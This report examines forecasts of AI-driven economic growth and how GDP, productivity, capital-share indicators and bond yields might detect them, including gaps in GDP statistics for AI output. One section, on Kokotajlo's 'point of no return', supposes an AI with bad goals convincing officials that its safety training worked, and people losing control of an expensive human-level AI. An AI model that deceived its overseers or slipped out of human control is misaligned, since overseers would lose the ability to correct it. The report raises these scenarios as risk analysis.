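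Clancy also argues that growth will face "a billion little bottlenecks", such as crops that need time to grow, jobs with no written instructions, licensing rules, and audiences who want human performers. He doesn't think any one of them would be enough to hold back growth. But they affect different industries, and the products of industries that escape them would become cheap, so those industries would shrink as a share of GDP. Much of AI's work might also go into competing efforts that cancel out, such as advertising for rival products. Besiroglu replies that a scarce resource can hold back growth only if it is vital, has no substitute and stays scarce despite great efforts to expand its supply. This test is reasonable for a mineral but works less well for laws or tastes, because spending more money doesn't simply produce more of them.

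By the end of the debate, Besiroglu had described anything from 25% to 75% as a reasonable probability. Karger and colleagues summarise his later review with Erdil as giving roughly 50%, so his published estimate has moved only a little of the way towards Clancy's. Clancy doubts that economic models can forecast conditions so far outside experience, and further modelling would not change his mind about that.

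### A century of progress in a decade

Some AI researchers and philosophers forecast the pace of invention instead of GDP. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They base this on their estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year.

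Rapid growth in the amount of research AI does has little effect at first because AI starts from a small base. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do, and that amount rises tenfold each year, a slower rate than MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate. AI would do as much research as people after two years, and a hundred times as much after four.

The research equation from the explosive growth models can be used to calculate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. If r = 0.32 and technology normally improves by 1% a year, a century of progress requires research effort to rise about 22-fold, because discoveries get harder. Making that progress in a decade requires ten times as much effort at every stage, or about 220 times today's level by the end. If researchers duplicate one another's work, so that λ is 0.5, effort must reach 2,200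 times today's level. AI research effort that grew tenfold a year would reach that level less than four years after matching human research effort.

The weak point is a mismatch between two measures of effort. The equation uses spending on research, which pays for laboratories, materials and clinical trials as well as thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth estimate covers only the thinking.

Some research also can't happen in parallel. A scientist often has to see the result of one experiment before designing the next, and a disease doesn't develop any faster when more researchers study it. If a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four of waiting, it would still take four years even if the thinking took no time, which is only two and a half times as fast. To finish in one year, the researchers would also have to cut the waiting by three-quarters.

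Besiroglu thinks a company could launch a hundred different rockets at once instead of waiting for each to fail, and that AI could design more informative experiments or replace some of them with simulations. Testing in parallel works well when researchers can list the promising designs in advance, but badly when each result determines what to try next, or when they need to know whether a drug is still safe after ten years.

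AI may change the direction of progress as well as its speed. If AI speeds up thinking more than it speeds up experiments, mathematics and software could advance by several centuries while medicine advanced by twenty years. No single number of years would then describe the decade, and "a century of progress" would misleadingly suggest a repeat of the 20th century, with its antibiotics, aeroplanes and washing machines. Someone who cared mostly about health would find the decade much less dramatic than a programmer would. The effect on GDP would also depend on whether people wanted to buy much more of whatever had improved.

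### How earlier forecasts have fared

AI researchers have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2016 survey, they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots could do so by 2023. Their expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has also only moved earlier. HLMI was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in the survey of late 2024, eight years later. Forecasts for specific tasks show a weaker version of this trend. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023 the expected date moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year.

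If forecasts were unbiased, revisions would go in both directions about equally often, so these revisions suggest that researchers used to underestimate progress. But they don't show that the latest date is right, because HLMI hasn't arrived and people may overreact to a few impressive years. In 2016, the same researchers expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, and progress on such physical tasks has been much closer to their predictions, or slower.

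Forecasts of accelerating growth have tended to be too high. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts, their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. A month before that date, the population is about 8 billion. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth stopped accelerating within a decade of the forecast.

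Superforecasters have the best documented record of any group in these surveys, but that record comes from questions about elections, wars and treaties. No forecast of growth after AGI can be checked yet, so nobody has a record on the question that matters most here. Being wrong about AI progress also doesn't necessarily mean being equally wrong about the economy. If the economists in the survey became certain of the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5%. To expect anything like explosive growth, they would have to change their minds about what capable AI does to an economy.

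## What economic indicators and bond yields show so far

If machines were starting to replace labour throughout the economy, output and productivity should grow faster, and more income should go to the owners of capital. Investors who expected this would also demand higher interest rates. Some of these indicators have risen in the United States, but growth in output and productivity is not clearly outside its earlier range.

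### Nordhaus's six tests

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", in which progress in computing and AI makes growth rise rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists the six signs he proposed looking for. The reasons for them come from growth models in which machines can replace people:

1. Capital substitutes easily for labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, adding machines can keep raising output even when the number of workers is fixed.
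2. Productivity growth rises. An accelerating economy produces more per worker each year, and the yearly gain keeps getting bigger.
3. Capital's share of income rises. When machines are good substitutes for people, a growing stock of them earns a growing share of income. When they are poor substitutes, cheap machines earn a falling share, as computers have.
4. The stock of capital grows faster than output, perhaps at an increasing pace, because people invest heavily in machines to replace labour.
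5. Computers and software make up a growing share of capital, since they are what drives this kind of growth.
6. More productivity growth goes unrecorded, because national accounts miss many of the benefits of digital goods.

Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". The answer depends most on the first test, which the economy would still fail because the estimates of this elasticity that Jones and Tonetti cite are all below one. AI that could do most jobs might change that quickly.

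### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, updates a set of similar indicators every month. The lab first called it the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and the information capital share.

The lab dropped the elasticity test because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It dropped unrecorded productivity for a similar reason but plans to add a measure of it later. The ratio of capital to output is a problematic indicator because it could move in either direction. Some kinds of capital might multiply before automation raises output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each machine would produce more and the ratio would fall. In the self-reproducing economy, where Y = A × K, the ratio is 1/A. The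 ratio was about 3.5 in the United States in 2019, but it would be 0.7 in an economy whose machines were productive enough for growth of 30% a year.

The lab added five measures to the three remaining tests: output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and capital's share of income along the whole supply chain. For example, suppose a company sells a computer for $100, pays its workers $40, keeps $20 for its owners and spends $40 on parts. If the suppliers' income is ultimately split equally between workers and owners of capital, the owners of capital receive $20 from the company and $20 from its suppliers, or 40% of the price. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines without paid labour at any stage.

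These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation | Recent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not clearly outside its past range |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Continues a long upward trend |
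| Supply-chain capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Supply-chain capital share, highest sector | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Continues a long upward trend |
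| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

About a month earlier, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had counted seven neutral readings, three mild and two strong. The counts then changed because the reading for real interest rates moved from neutral to mild. The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation in either version.

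To classify an indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and account for the tendency of high years to follow other high years. If the indicator is a share, which can't rise past 100%, they first convert it to a scale without an upper limit. They then simulate many possible values for the years after 2019, centred on the trend line's value in 2010. They count the latest one-year average as strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, mild evidence if it is from the 80th to the 95th, and contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th.

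Because the simulations stay at the 2010 level, an indicator that was already rising can count as strong evidence without speeding up. Suppose capital's share of income was 40% in 2010 and has risen 0.2 percentage points every year since well before then. By 2026 it would be 43.2%. If random fluctuations typically move it by 1.5 points, the simulations' 95th percentile is about 42.5%, so the 2026 share would count as strong evidence, even though it would take about another 280 years to reach 100% at that pace.

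The researchers deliberately chose a method that counts persistent trends and counts an indicator that had been falling only once it regains its old level. This suits Nordhaus's theory, in which a long rise in the capital share is itself a warning sign. It is less useful for finding out whether AI has changed anything since 2022. That would require comparing the latest figures with the old trend extended forward, and the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their earlier trends.

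If nothing had changed since 2010, each of the twelve indicators would still have a 20% chance of a mild or strong reading. We would expect two or three such readings, but there are six. That would happen only about 2% of the time if the indicators were independent, but they aren't. Three of the six measure the share of computers, software or research in the capital stock, so a single investment boom could raise all three. An earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* cautioned that its indicators are consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but do not prove that it is coming.

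The capital share is also hard to measure. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official figures showing that American workers received 53.0% of output in that quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The economic data company Haver Analytics argues that this series is misleading because it counts sales taxes and customs duties as part of output. Neither workers nor owners of capital receive that money, and customs duties have recently surged. When it excludes those taxes, Haver Analytics finds no decline in labour's share since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

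For example, if an economy produces $100, pays $8 in such taxes and gives workers $53, workers receive 57.6% of what remains after the taxes. If the taxes rise to $9 and workers still receive 57.6% of the remainder, they get $52.40. Their official share falls from 53% to 52.4%, even though no income has shifted from workers to capital.

### US growth and productivity in 2026

Several economists thought in early 2026 that AI had begun to raise national productivity. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), pointed out that output in information and communication industries had risen while employment fell. Imas (2026) wrote in March, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that revised national figures showed signs of AI's effect that earlier data had not. Federal Reserve staff (2026) were more cautious in a July note. They saw the economy reorganising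 around AI, but found that real effects were concentrated in certain areas and that signs of broad transformation in output or employment were limited.

GDP growth has since been strong. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, meaning that output rose about 1.1% during the quarter and would rise 4.3% over a year at that pace. Adding up incomes instead of spending gives 4.4%.

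| US measure | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| GDP, first quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| GDP, second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| GDP, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% |
| Labour productivity, third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% |
| Labour productivity, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Labour productivity, since the end of 2019 | 2.2% |
| Labour productivity, 2007–2019 | 1.5% |

A single strong quarter is weak evidence about the trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth rising from 0.1% in early 2025 to 4% in the next quarter, then falling to 0.2% at the end of the year. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports a forecast of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

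The growth estimates also change. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, and the third estimate was 2.2%. The agency raised its third-quarter figure from 3.4% to 4.3% within a month. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had revised their estimates of software prices. The next estimate is due on 23 December.

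Investment also makes GDP growth harder to interpret, because building a data centre adds to GDP at the time, whether or not the AI inside later makes anyone more productive. Growth from an AI construction boom therefore isn't yet the growth that models of automation predict, although the predicted growth would also require a lot of construction.

Labour productivity is closer to what those models describe, and its growth has been 0.7 percentage points faster since the end of 2019 than in the previous business cycle. But that period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, which closed many businesses with low productivity. If AI were causing a steady acceleration, growth in the latest year should be higher than the average since 2019. It was almost the same, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The agency published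 that figure before GDP was revised upward, so its next estimate may be somewhat higher.

### How long an acceleration takes to detect

Even perfect statistics would reveal a modest acceleration slowly, because recessions, wars and recoveries move growth from year to year. Suppose annual growth typically differs from its trend by 2 percentage points, which is about the size of US fluctuations since 1950. Averaging n years reduces this noise to 2/√n points. If one counts a rise in the trend as detected once it is twice as large as the remaining noise, the time required is

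n = (2 × noise ÷ rise in trend)²

For a rise of one point, this gives (2 × 2 ÷ 1)² = 16 years.

| Rise in trend growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 |
| 1 point | 16 |
| 2 points | 4 |
| 5 points | 1 |
| 10 points | 1 |

The formula makes small changes look easier to detect than they are, because it assumes that economists know the old trend exactly and that one bad year doesn't make another more likely. Even if both assumptions held, a real one-point rise would go undetected about half the time after 16 years. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 32 years. If productivity were as noisy as output, the 0.7-point improvement since 2019 would be smaller than the ordinary noise in a seven-year average.

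GDP data can settle some disputes about AI's effect on growth quickly, but others hardly at all. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% in the year to 2030, which is too high to mistake for a normal boom. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth in the late 2040s to be only one percentage point higher if AI progress was rapid. Even if they are right, the evidence might not be clear until the 2060s.

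An acceleration that starts small would also go unnoticed until it was well advanced. Suppose AI adds 0.25 points to growth in the first year and its contribution doubles every year. The contribution reaches 4 points in the fifth year, when it first stands out from the noise. Three years later it is 32 points, and growth is explosive. Anyone who waited for clear evidence in GDP would have about three years to react, minus the time statisticians need to publish and revise their figures.

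### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices might give earlier warning because investors trade on what they expect. The relevant measure is the real interest rate, the return after inflation. Investors can observe it in the yields on US Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

A standard formula connects the real rate r to expected growth in consumption per person, g:

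r = ρ + θg

Here ρ is impatience, the return people would want for waiting even if they didn't expect to get richer, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person's consumption rises. With θ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% implies 31%. If θ is 2, the rates are 5% and 61%. Someone who expected their income to grow 30% a year would expect to be almost 14 times richer in ten years, so they would have little reason to save now at 3% and might want to borrow. Not everyone can borrow at once, so the interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. The models of full automation also imply higher rates, because borrowers would pay more for money to invest in very productive machines.

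Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish develop this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2025), and add that fear of extinction would also raise rates. If people thought there was a 5% chance each year that nobody would survive, they would have less reason to save and would want about 5 percentage points more interest to do so. Low real rates are therefore evidence against investors expecting either explosive growth or an early catastrophe, but high rates wouldn't show which of the two they expected.

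They found that, in ordinary times, long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster economic growth. In an early 2023 essay, the three researchers concluded from the low yields at the time that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. They argued that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting on higher rates.

That conclusion is stronger against confident predictions of explosive growth than against moderate probabilities. Suppose growth either stays at 2% for the next decade or jumps to 30% after five years. The formula, with ρ = 1% and θ = 1, then gives these yields on a ten-year inflation-protected bond:

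| Probability that growth jumps | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17% |

If explosive growth had a 10% chance, weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities would give 4.4%. The yield is lower because investors care most about what the bond pays if growth stays slow, when they will be poorer and need the money more. If investors gave explosive growth a 10% chance, the yield would be only 0.8 points higher than if they ruled it out, and many other things could explain a difference that small.

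Uncertainty further reduces the effect of expected growth on interest rates, because people who face bigger risks want more safe assets. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer investors' expectations from companies' spending on AI. They find expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a large risk of much better or worse outcomes. Under the simple formula with θ = 1, five extra percentage points of growth would raise interest rates by five points. In their model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points.

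The simple formula also treats everyone as an average consumer. If the gains from AI went mostly to a few shareholders, other people might expect little growth in their own consumption. Workers who feared losing their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down even as economic forecasts improved.

### What bond yields show

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines how investors respond to AI progress, using bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields moved by economically large amounts and fell on average. Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds, TIPS and corporate bonds all stayed lower for weeks.

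Andrews and Farboodi draw two possible explanations from a standard economic model. Investors may have lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or they may now consider extreme outcomes, such as extinction or extraordinary economic abundance, less likely. This is evidence against the idea that each new AI model convinces investors that explosive growth is closer.

Changes in bond yields after major AI model releases are weaker evidence of what investors expect overall than of how their expectations changed. Investors usually know a release is coming, so yields respond to how the model differs from what they expected. A release that slightly disappointed them could lower yields even if they still expected AI to transform the economy. There have also been few major releases, and other economic news arrives in the weeks after each one.

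Since then, real yields have risen enough for the Stanford researchers to call the rise mild evidence of transformation. Investors may have started to expect faster growth. Yields may also have risen because companies need to borrow heavily to build data centres, which raises rates even if the investment turns out to be a mistake.

Inflation and monetary policy could explain July's bond yields largely without AI. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that consumer prices rose 3.6% in the year to September, after war with Iran pushed energy prices up sharply and tariffs added to costs. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates that month for the first time in three years. The increase came too late to explain the July reading directly, but bond yields also depend on the rates investors expect, and inflation had been above the 2% target for more than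 five years.

Comparing bonds of different maturities would help separate these explanations. Monetary policy mostly affects real rates over the next few years, so a rise caused by tight policy should fade at longer horizons. Expected growth from AI should raise the rates implied for the years when investors think AGI will arrive. But heavy government borrowing could also raise rates for those later years, so the comparison would not fully separate its effect from that of AI.

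### Decisive events could come before growth

Kokotajlo has a different objection to using GDP as a warning sign. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could easily come before growth speeds up. Advances in AI would cause both events, but different advances might cause each one, and one effect could take much longer than the other.

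To accelerate the world economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace many workers, and companies have to design products, build factories and overcome established competitors. Political influence might require much less. Kokotajlo imagines a system that costs a million dollars a day to run, which is far too expensive for ordinary work but acceptable to a political faction that wants a brilliant strategist. An AI with bad goals might only need to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. In other scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI out of the market, or someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe before it transforms industry.

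His historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output appeared to be on much the same path as before. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850, generations after the decisive events for many of the people Europeans had conquered.

The precedent shows that power can shift a long way without an obvious boom, but Roodman's figures suggest that growth did rise slightly. Annual growth was about 0.14 percentage points higher between 1500 and 1820 than in the five centuries before, though these periods are too long to show whether the rise came before 1700. Nobody at the time could have seen it, because with yearly noise of 2 points, detecting a rise that small would take about 800 years.

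Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to takeoff speeds. In one of his scenarios, companies take years to deploy inventions, so the world becomes alarmed about AI and has several warnings of danger while output still grows normally. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year. In another, a government project suddenly produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. People soon lose control of it, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Under Christiano's definition, the first takeoff is fast and the second is slow, although people have far more time to prepare in the first.

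He accepts that the order could be reversed, with the point of no return coming years after growth accelerates. Most of his scenarios require an AI that is extraordinarily good at persuasion, politics or war while AI in general is still doing little for the economy. That is possible, but companies already have strong reasons to sell persuasive and strategically capable AI as soon as they can make it, which would tend to bring the point of no return and the acceleration in growth closer together.

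GDP could also miss important changes if capable AI exists but doesn't make everyone rich. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short online post, suggests this could happen if governments keep AI out of industries such as housing and medicine. The post also raises the question of which measures would have shown computers replacing typists, and employment by occupation is an obvious candidate. In the payroll data the Stanford Digital Economy Lab analysed, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen 3.8% a year since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and risen 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

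Among workers of all ages, the same comparison gives growth rates of 1.1% and 2.0% a year. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample when ChatGPT appeared, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total. The cause is disputed. Other researchers attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work, and the Budget Lab at Yale finds little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. Still, narrower data can reveal a change that would not show up in GDP, and direct measures of the speed of AI research could reveal one even earlier.

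Realised output remains worth tracking because it shows how much AI has raised production across the economy, which those measures can't. AI systems might pass every exam and still do little useful work, or do it in only a few industries. Several years of 10% growth would show that they had raised production enormously, and would refute forecasts that AI would add only a fraction of a percentage point to annual growth. Slow growth is less informative. Another three years at 2% to 3% would refute predictions of an explosion by 2029, but would be consistent with a forecast of full automation in 2035.

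## What official statistics miss about the AI economy

Slow GDP growth could also mean that statisticians are missing some of what AI adds to output. US figures leave out most of the value of AI chips that American companies design but foreign factories make. Price indices may miss much of the improvement in AI services. GDP also excludes most of the benefit people get from free products, and most of the work firms do to reorganise around a new technology.

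Leaving output out of GDP lowers measured growth only while that output is growing faster than the rest of the economy. Suppose measured GDP rises 2%, from $30,000 billion to $30,600 billion, while uncounted output rises from $60 billion to $150 billion. True growth is then 2.3%. If uncounted output stays at $150 billion the next year, measured growth is almost exactly right, even though measured GDP is still too low.

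### How AI enters GDP

GDP counts only final products, so when a company uses AI to make something else, the AI's value is counted as part of the price of what the company sells. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for an AI coding tool and sells the resulting program for $100. The AI supplier contributes $25 to GDP and the software company $75. If the tool makes programmers more productive, the gain should appear in the software company's profits, but the accounts don't show that AI caused it.

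The detailed US accounts have no category solely for AI, though they track three kinds of powered circular saw blade separately. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* therefore estimates AI's effect indirectly. In its main model, AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. BEA director Arora (2026) promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of 2026.

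Much of the investment in data centres pays for imported equipment, which isn't part of US output. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculate that technology investment added more than one percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and about 0.3 points after subtracting them. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the three quarters, the net contribution made up about a fifth of growth.

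Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI had added $160 billion to US output since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, according to *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Official GDP included only $45 billion of this, or about 0.1 points a year. The economists attribute the gap to chips being intermediate goods, which GDP counts only when someone buys the final product. That can't make GDP too low by itself, because the price of the final product includes the chip. An error in the trade figures is a more convincing explanation for some of the missing output.

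### Chips designed in America and made abroad

Nvidia designs AI chips in the United States, pays companies such as TSMC in Taiwan to make them, and sells most of them to foreign server makers. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives the example of a chip that Nvidia pays a foreign manufacturer $10,000 to make. A foreign server maker buys the chip for $40,000 and sells it, inside a server, to an American data centre for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value and the foreign companies $20,000.

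| | Correct accounts | Actual accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| US exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| US imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, so statisticians subtract it from GDP. They should also add it as an export, but they have no record of one. Customs officials record goods that cross the border, and this chip is already abroad when Nvidia sells it. TSMC doesn't pay for the design, so there is no export of intellectual property either. Nor does the sale count as "merchanting", which covers goods that a company buys and resells abroad in the same condition, because Nvidia buys bare pieces of silicon and has them packaged into chips before selling them.

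Epoch AI asked the BEA to confirm this analysis, and the agency replied that neither customs documents nor other sources provide the information it would need. Taiwan's statisticians correctly exclude Nvidia's margin from Taiwan's GDP, so it is missing from gross world product as well.

Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't create the same gap as Nvidia. When Apple imports an iPhone, the import price is what Apple paid the manufacturer, and Apple adds its markup when it sells the phone in the United States. When Apple sells an iPhone abroad, a foreign subsidiary usually sends the markup back as a payment for intellectual property. Other American chip designers do create the gap, but including the next four largest would barely change the estimate.

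To estimate the missing amount, Epoch AI uses the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States, which averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025. This implies that official figures have recently understated annual US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. The proxy could be too high, because Nvidia may import some chips at cost, or too low, because it excludes some of what Nvidia spends in the United States on coordinating production. Carpinelli and colleagues had raised the possibility of this problem in a footnote seven months before Epoch AI, which thought it had gone unnoticed.

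If Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially, official statistics will understate growth by 1.78 percentage points at the end of 2028. This figure mechanically extrapolates the trend. In an economy of about $33 trillion, it would require nearly $600 billion of extra income in a year, or about five times Nvidia's entire US pre-tax income in the year to January 2026. Competition or a pause in data-centre construction could easily prevent this. If Nvidia's profits fell, official statistics would overstate growth instead.

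Statisticians can also add up incomes instead of spending, which gives gross domestic income (GDI). In principle GDI equals GDP, and it does include the wages, profits and taxes from Nvidia's American work. Yet GDI was 0.9% lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026. GDI has its own errors, partly because people underreport their income to the tax authorities.

Comparing growth rates removes constant errors, but the evidence is still mixed. Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* gives GDI growth of 2.6% for the second quarter of 2026, 0.4 points faster than GDP. In the third quarter, the difference was only 0.1 points. Ordinary revisions, such as the 0.7-point increase from 1.5% to 2.2%, are also bigger than the Nvidia gap.

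### The price of light

The chip problem is about where people create value. A much older problem is how to count a product that keeps improving. William Nordhaus, who later proposed the six tests for a singularity, demonstrated this problem in the 1990s using the history of artificial light.

A conventional price index tracks the prices of what people buy to light their homes, such as candles, kerosene and electricity. Nordhaus instead calculated the price of the light itself, per 1,000 lumen-hours. For ancient lighting, he burned sesame oil in a Roman lamp and measured its brightness. A Babylonian labourer had to work more than 40 hours for 1,000 lumen-hours of light. The same amount took about five hours of work to buy in candles in 1800, and less than half a second to get from a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992.

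Nordhaus estimated that conventional indices had overstated the growth of lighting prices by about 3.6% a year since 1800, or by a factor of roughly 1,000 in total. Even an error that large would lower measured GDP growth by less than 0.04 percentage points a year if light made up only 1% of spending. AI also accounts for a small share of spending, but its quality-adjusted price seems to be falling far faster than the price of light did.

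### Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to measure all American AI output, whichever industry produces it. They start with estimates of how much electricity AI data centres use, then work out how many hours the chips run from the types installed and the power each one needs. They multiply those hours by the price of renting the chips. This gives the value of AI computing even when a company uses its own chips or gives the service away. A separate estimate based on chip sales gives broadly similar results after adjusting for its worldwide coverage.

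| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing capacity, in Nvidia H100 chips | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Nominal AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Real AI GDP (2023 = 100) | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |

Korinek and McKelvey then assume that half of the computing is used to train and develop models and the other half is used for inference, or running finished models for users. For inference, they build a deflator from prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. Korinek and McKelvey sort models into tiers by benchmark performance and find the lowest price per token in each tier.

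Within a tier, the price per token falls about 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens. But models give longer answers each year, using about 2.2 times as many tokens for the same benchmark question. A dollar therefore buys about 16 times as many answers as a year earlier (35 divided by 2.2), so the price per answer falls about 94% a year. Nominal spending on inference is rising 2.4-fold a year, so real inference output rises about 39-fold.

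The deflator for training changes more slowly. The computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year while computing capacity triples, so real training output grows about ninefold a year.

To get from production to AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all AI data centres and laboratories are on an island. The island exports AI services, invests in new models, and imports electricity and human labour. In 2025, training was worth $110 billion, and AI services brought in $164 billion, assuming companies charge 1.5 times the cost of the computing. Subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour leaves an AI GDP of $251 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

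Nominal AI GDP grew about 145% a year in both 2024 and 2025, while real AI GDP grew about 2,600%. The difference comes from falling prices. In 2023 dollars, AI GDP in 2025 was $31 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy. Nobody would have paid that much for it in 2023, so the figure is better read as an index of AI production than as an amount of money.

### How much of that growth is real

The main weakness is the reliance on benchmarks, because a cheap model may match last year's best on a standard test and still do worse on a long, messy task for a paying customer. The blog Conversable Economist adds that further gains in speed and capability can be worth less and less to users. If a model already summarises emails well enough, a smarter one doesn't make the summaries 16 times as valuable. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain,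 and note that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

The deflator could also fall too slowly. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after its introduction, so the index doesn't count the benefit of doing things that were previously impossible at any price.

The equal split of computing between training and inference rests on anecdotal evidence. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that real AI production, before the adjustments for AI GDP, grew about 2,300% in 2024. If inference used a quarter of computing, their method would give about 1,500%, and if it used three-quarters, about 3,000%. The choice of index matters about as much. Their figure is a simple weighted average of the two growth rates, whereas a Fisher index would give about 1,750% with the equal split. They also hold the rental price of each type of chip constant and assume that AI companies' profit margins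 haven't changed much. Only a very large error in these assumptions would make the growth look ordinary.

The effect on overall US growth is much less certain. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that counting the quality improvements would have added at most 2 percentage points to growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, assuming every improvement in AI passes fully into final output. But if a law firm uses better AI to produce the same contracts for the same fees, a corrected deflator would raise the AI company's real output and the law firm's real inputs by the same amount. GDP would change only if the AI went directly to final buyers, or if statisticians had also missed an improvement in the contracts.

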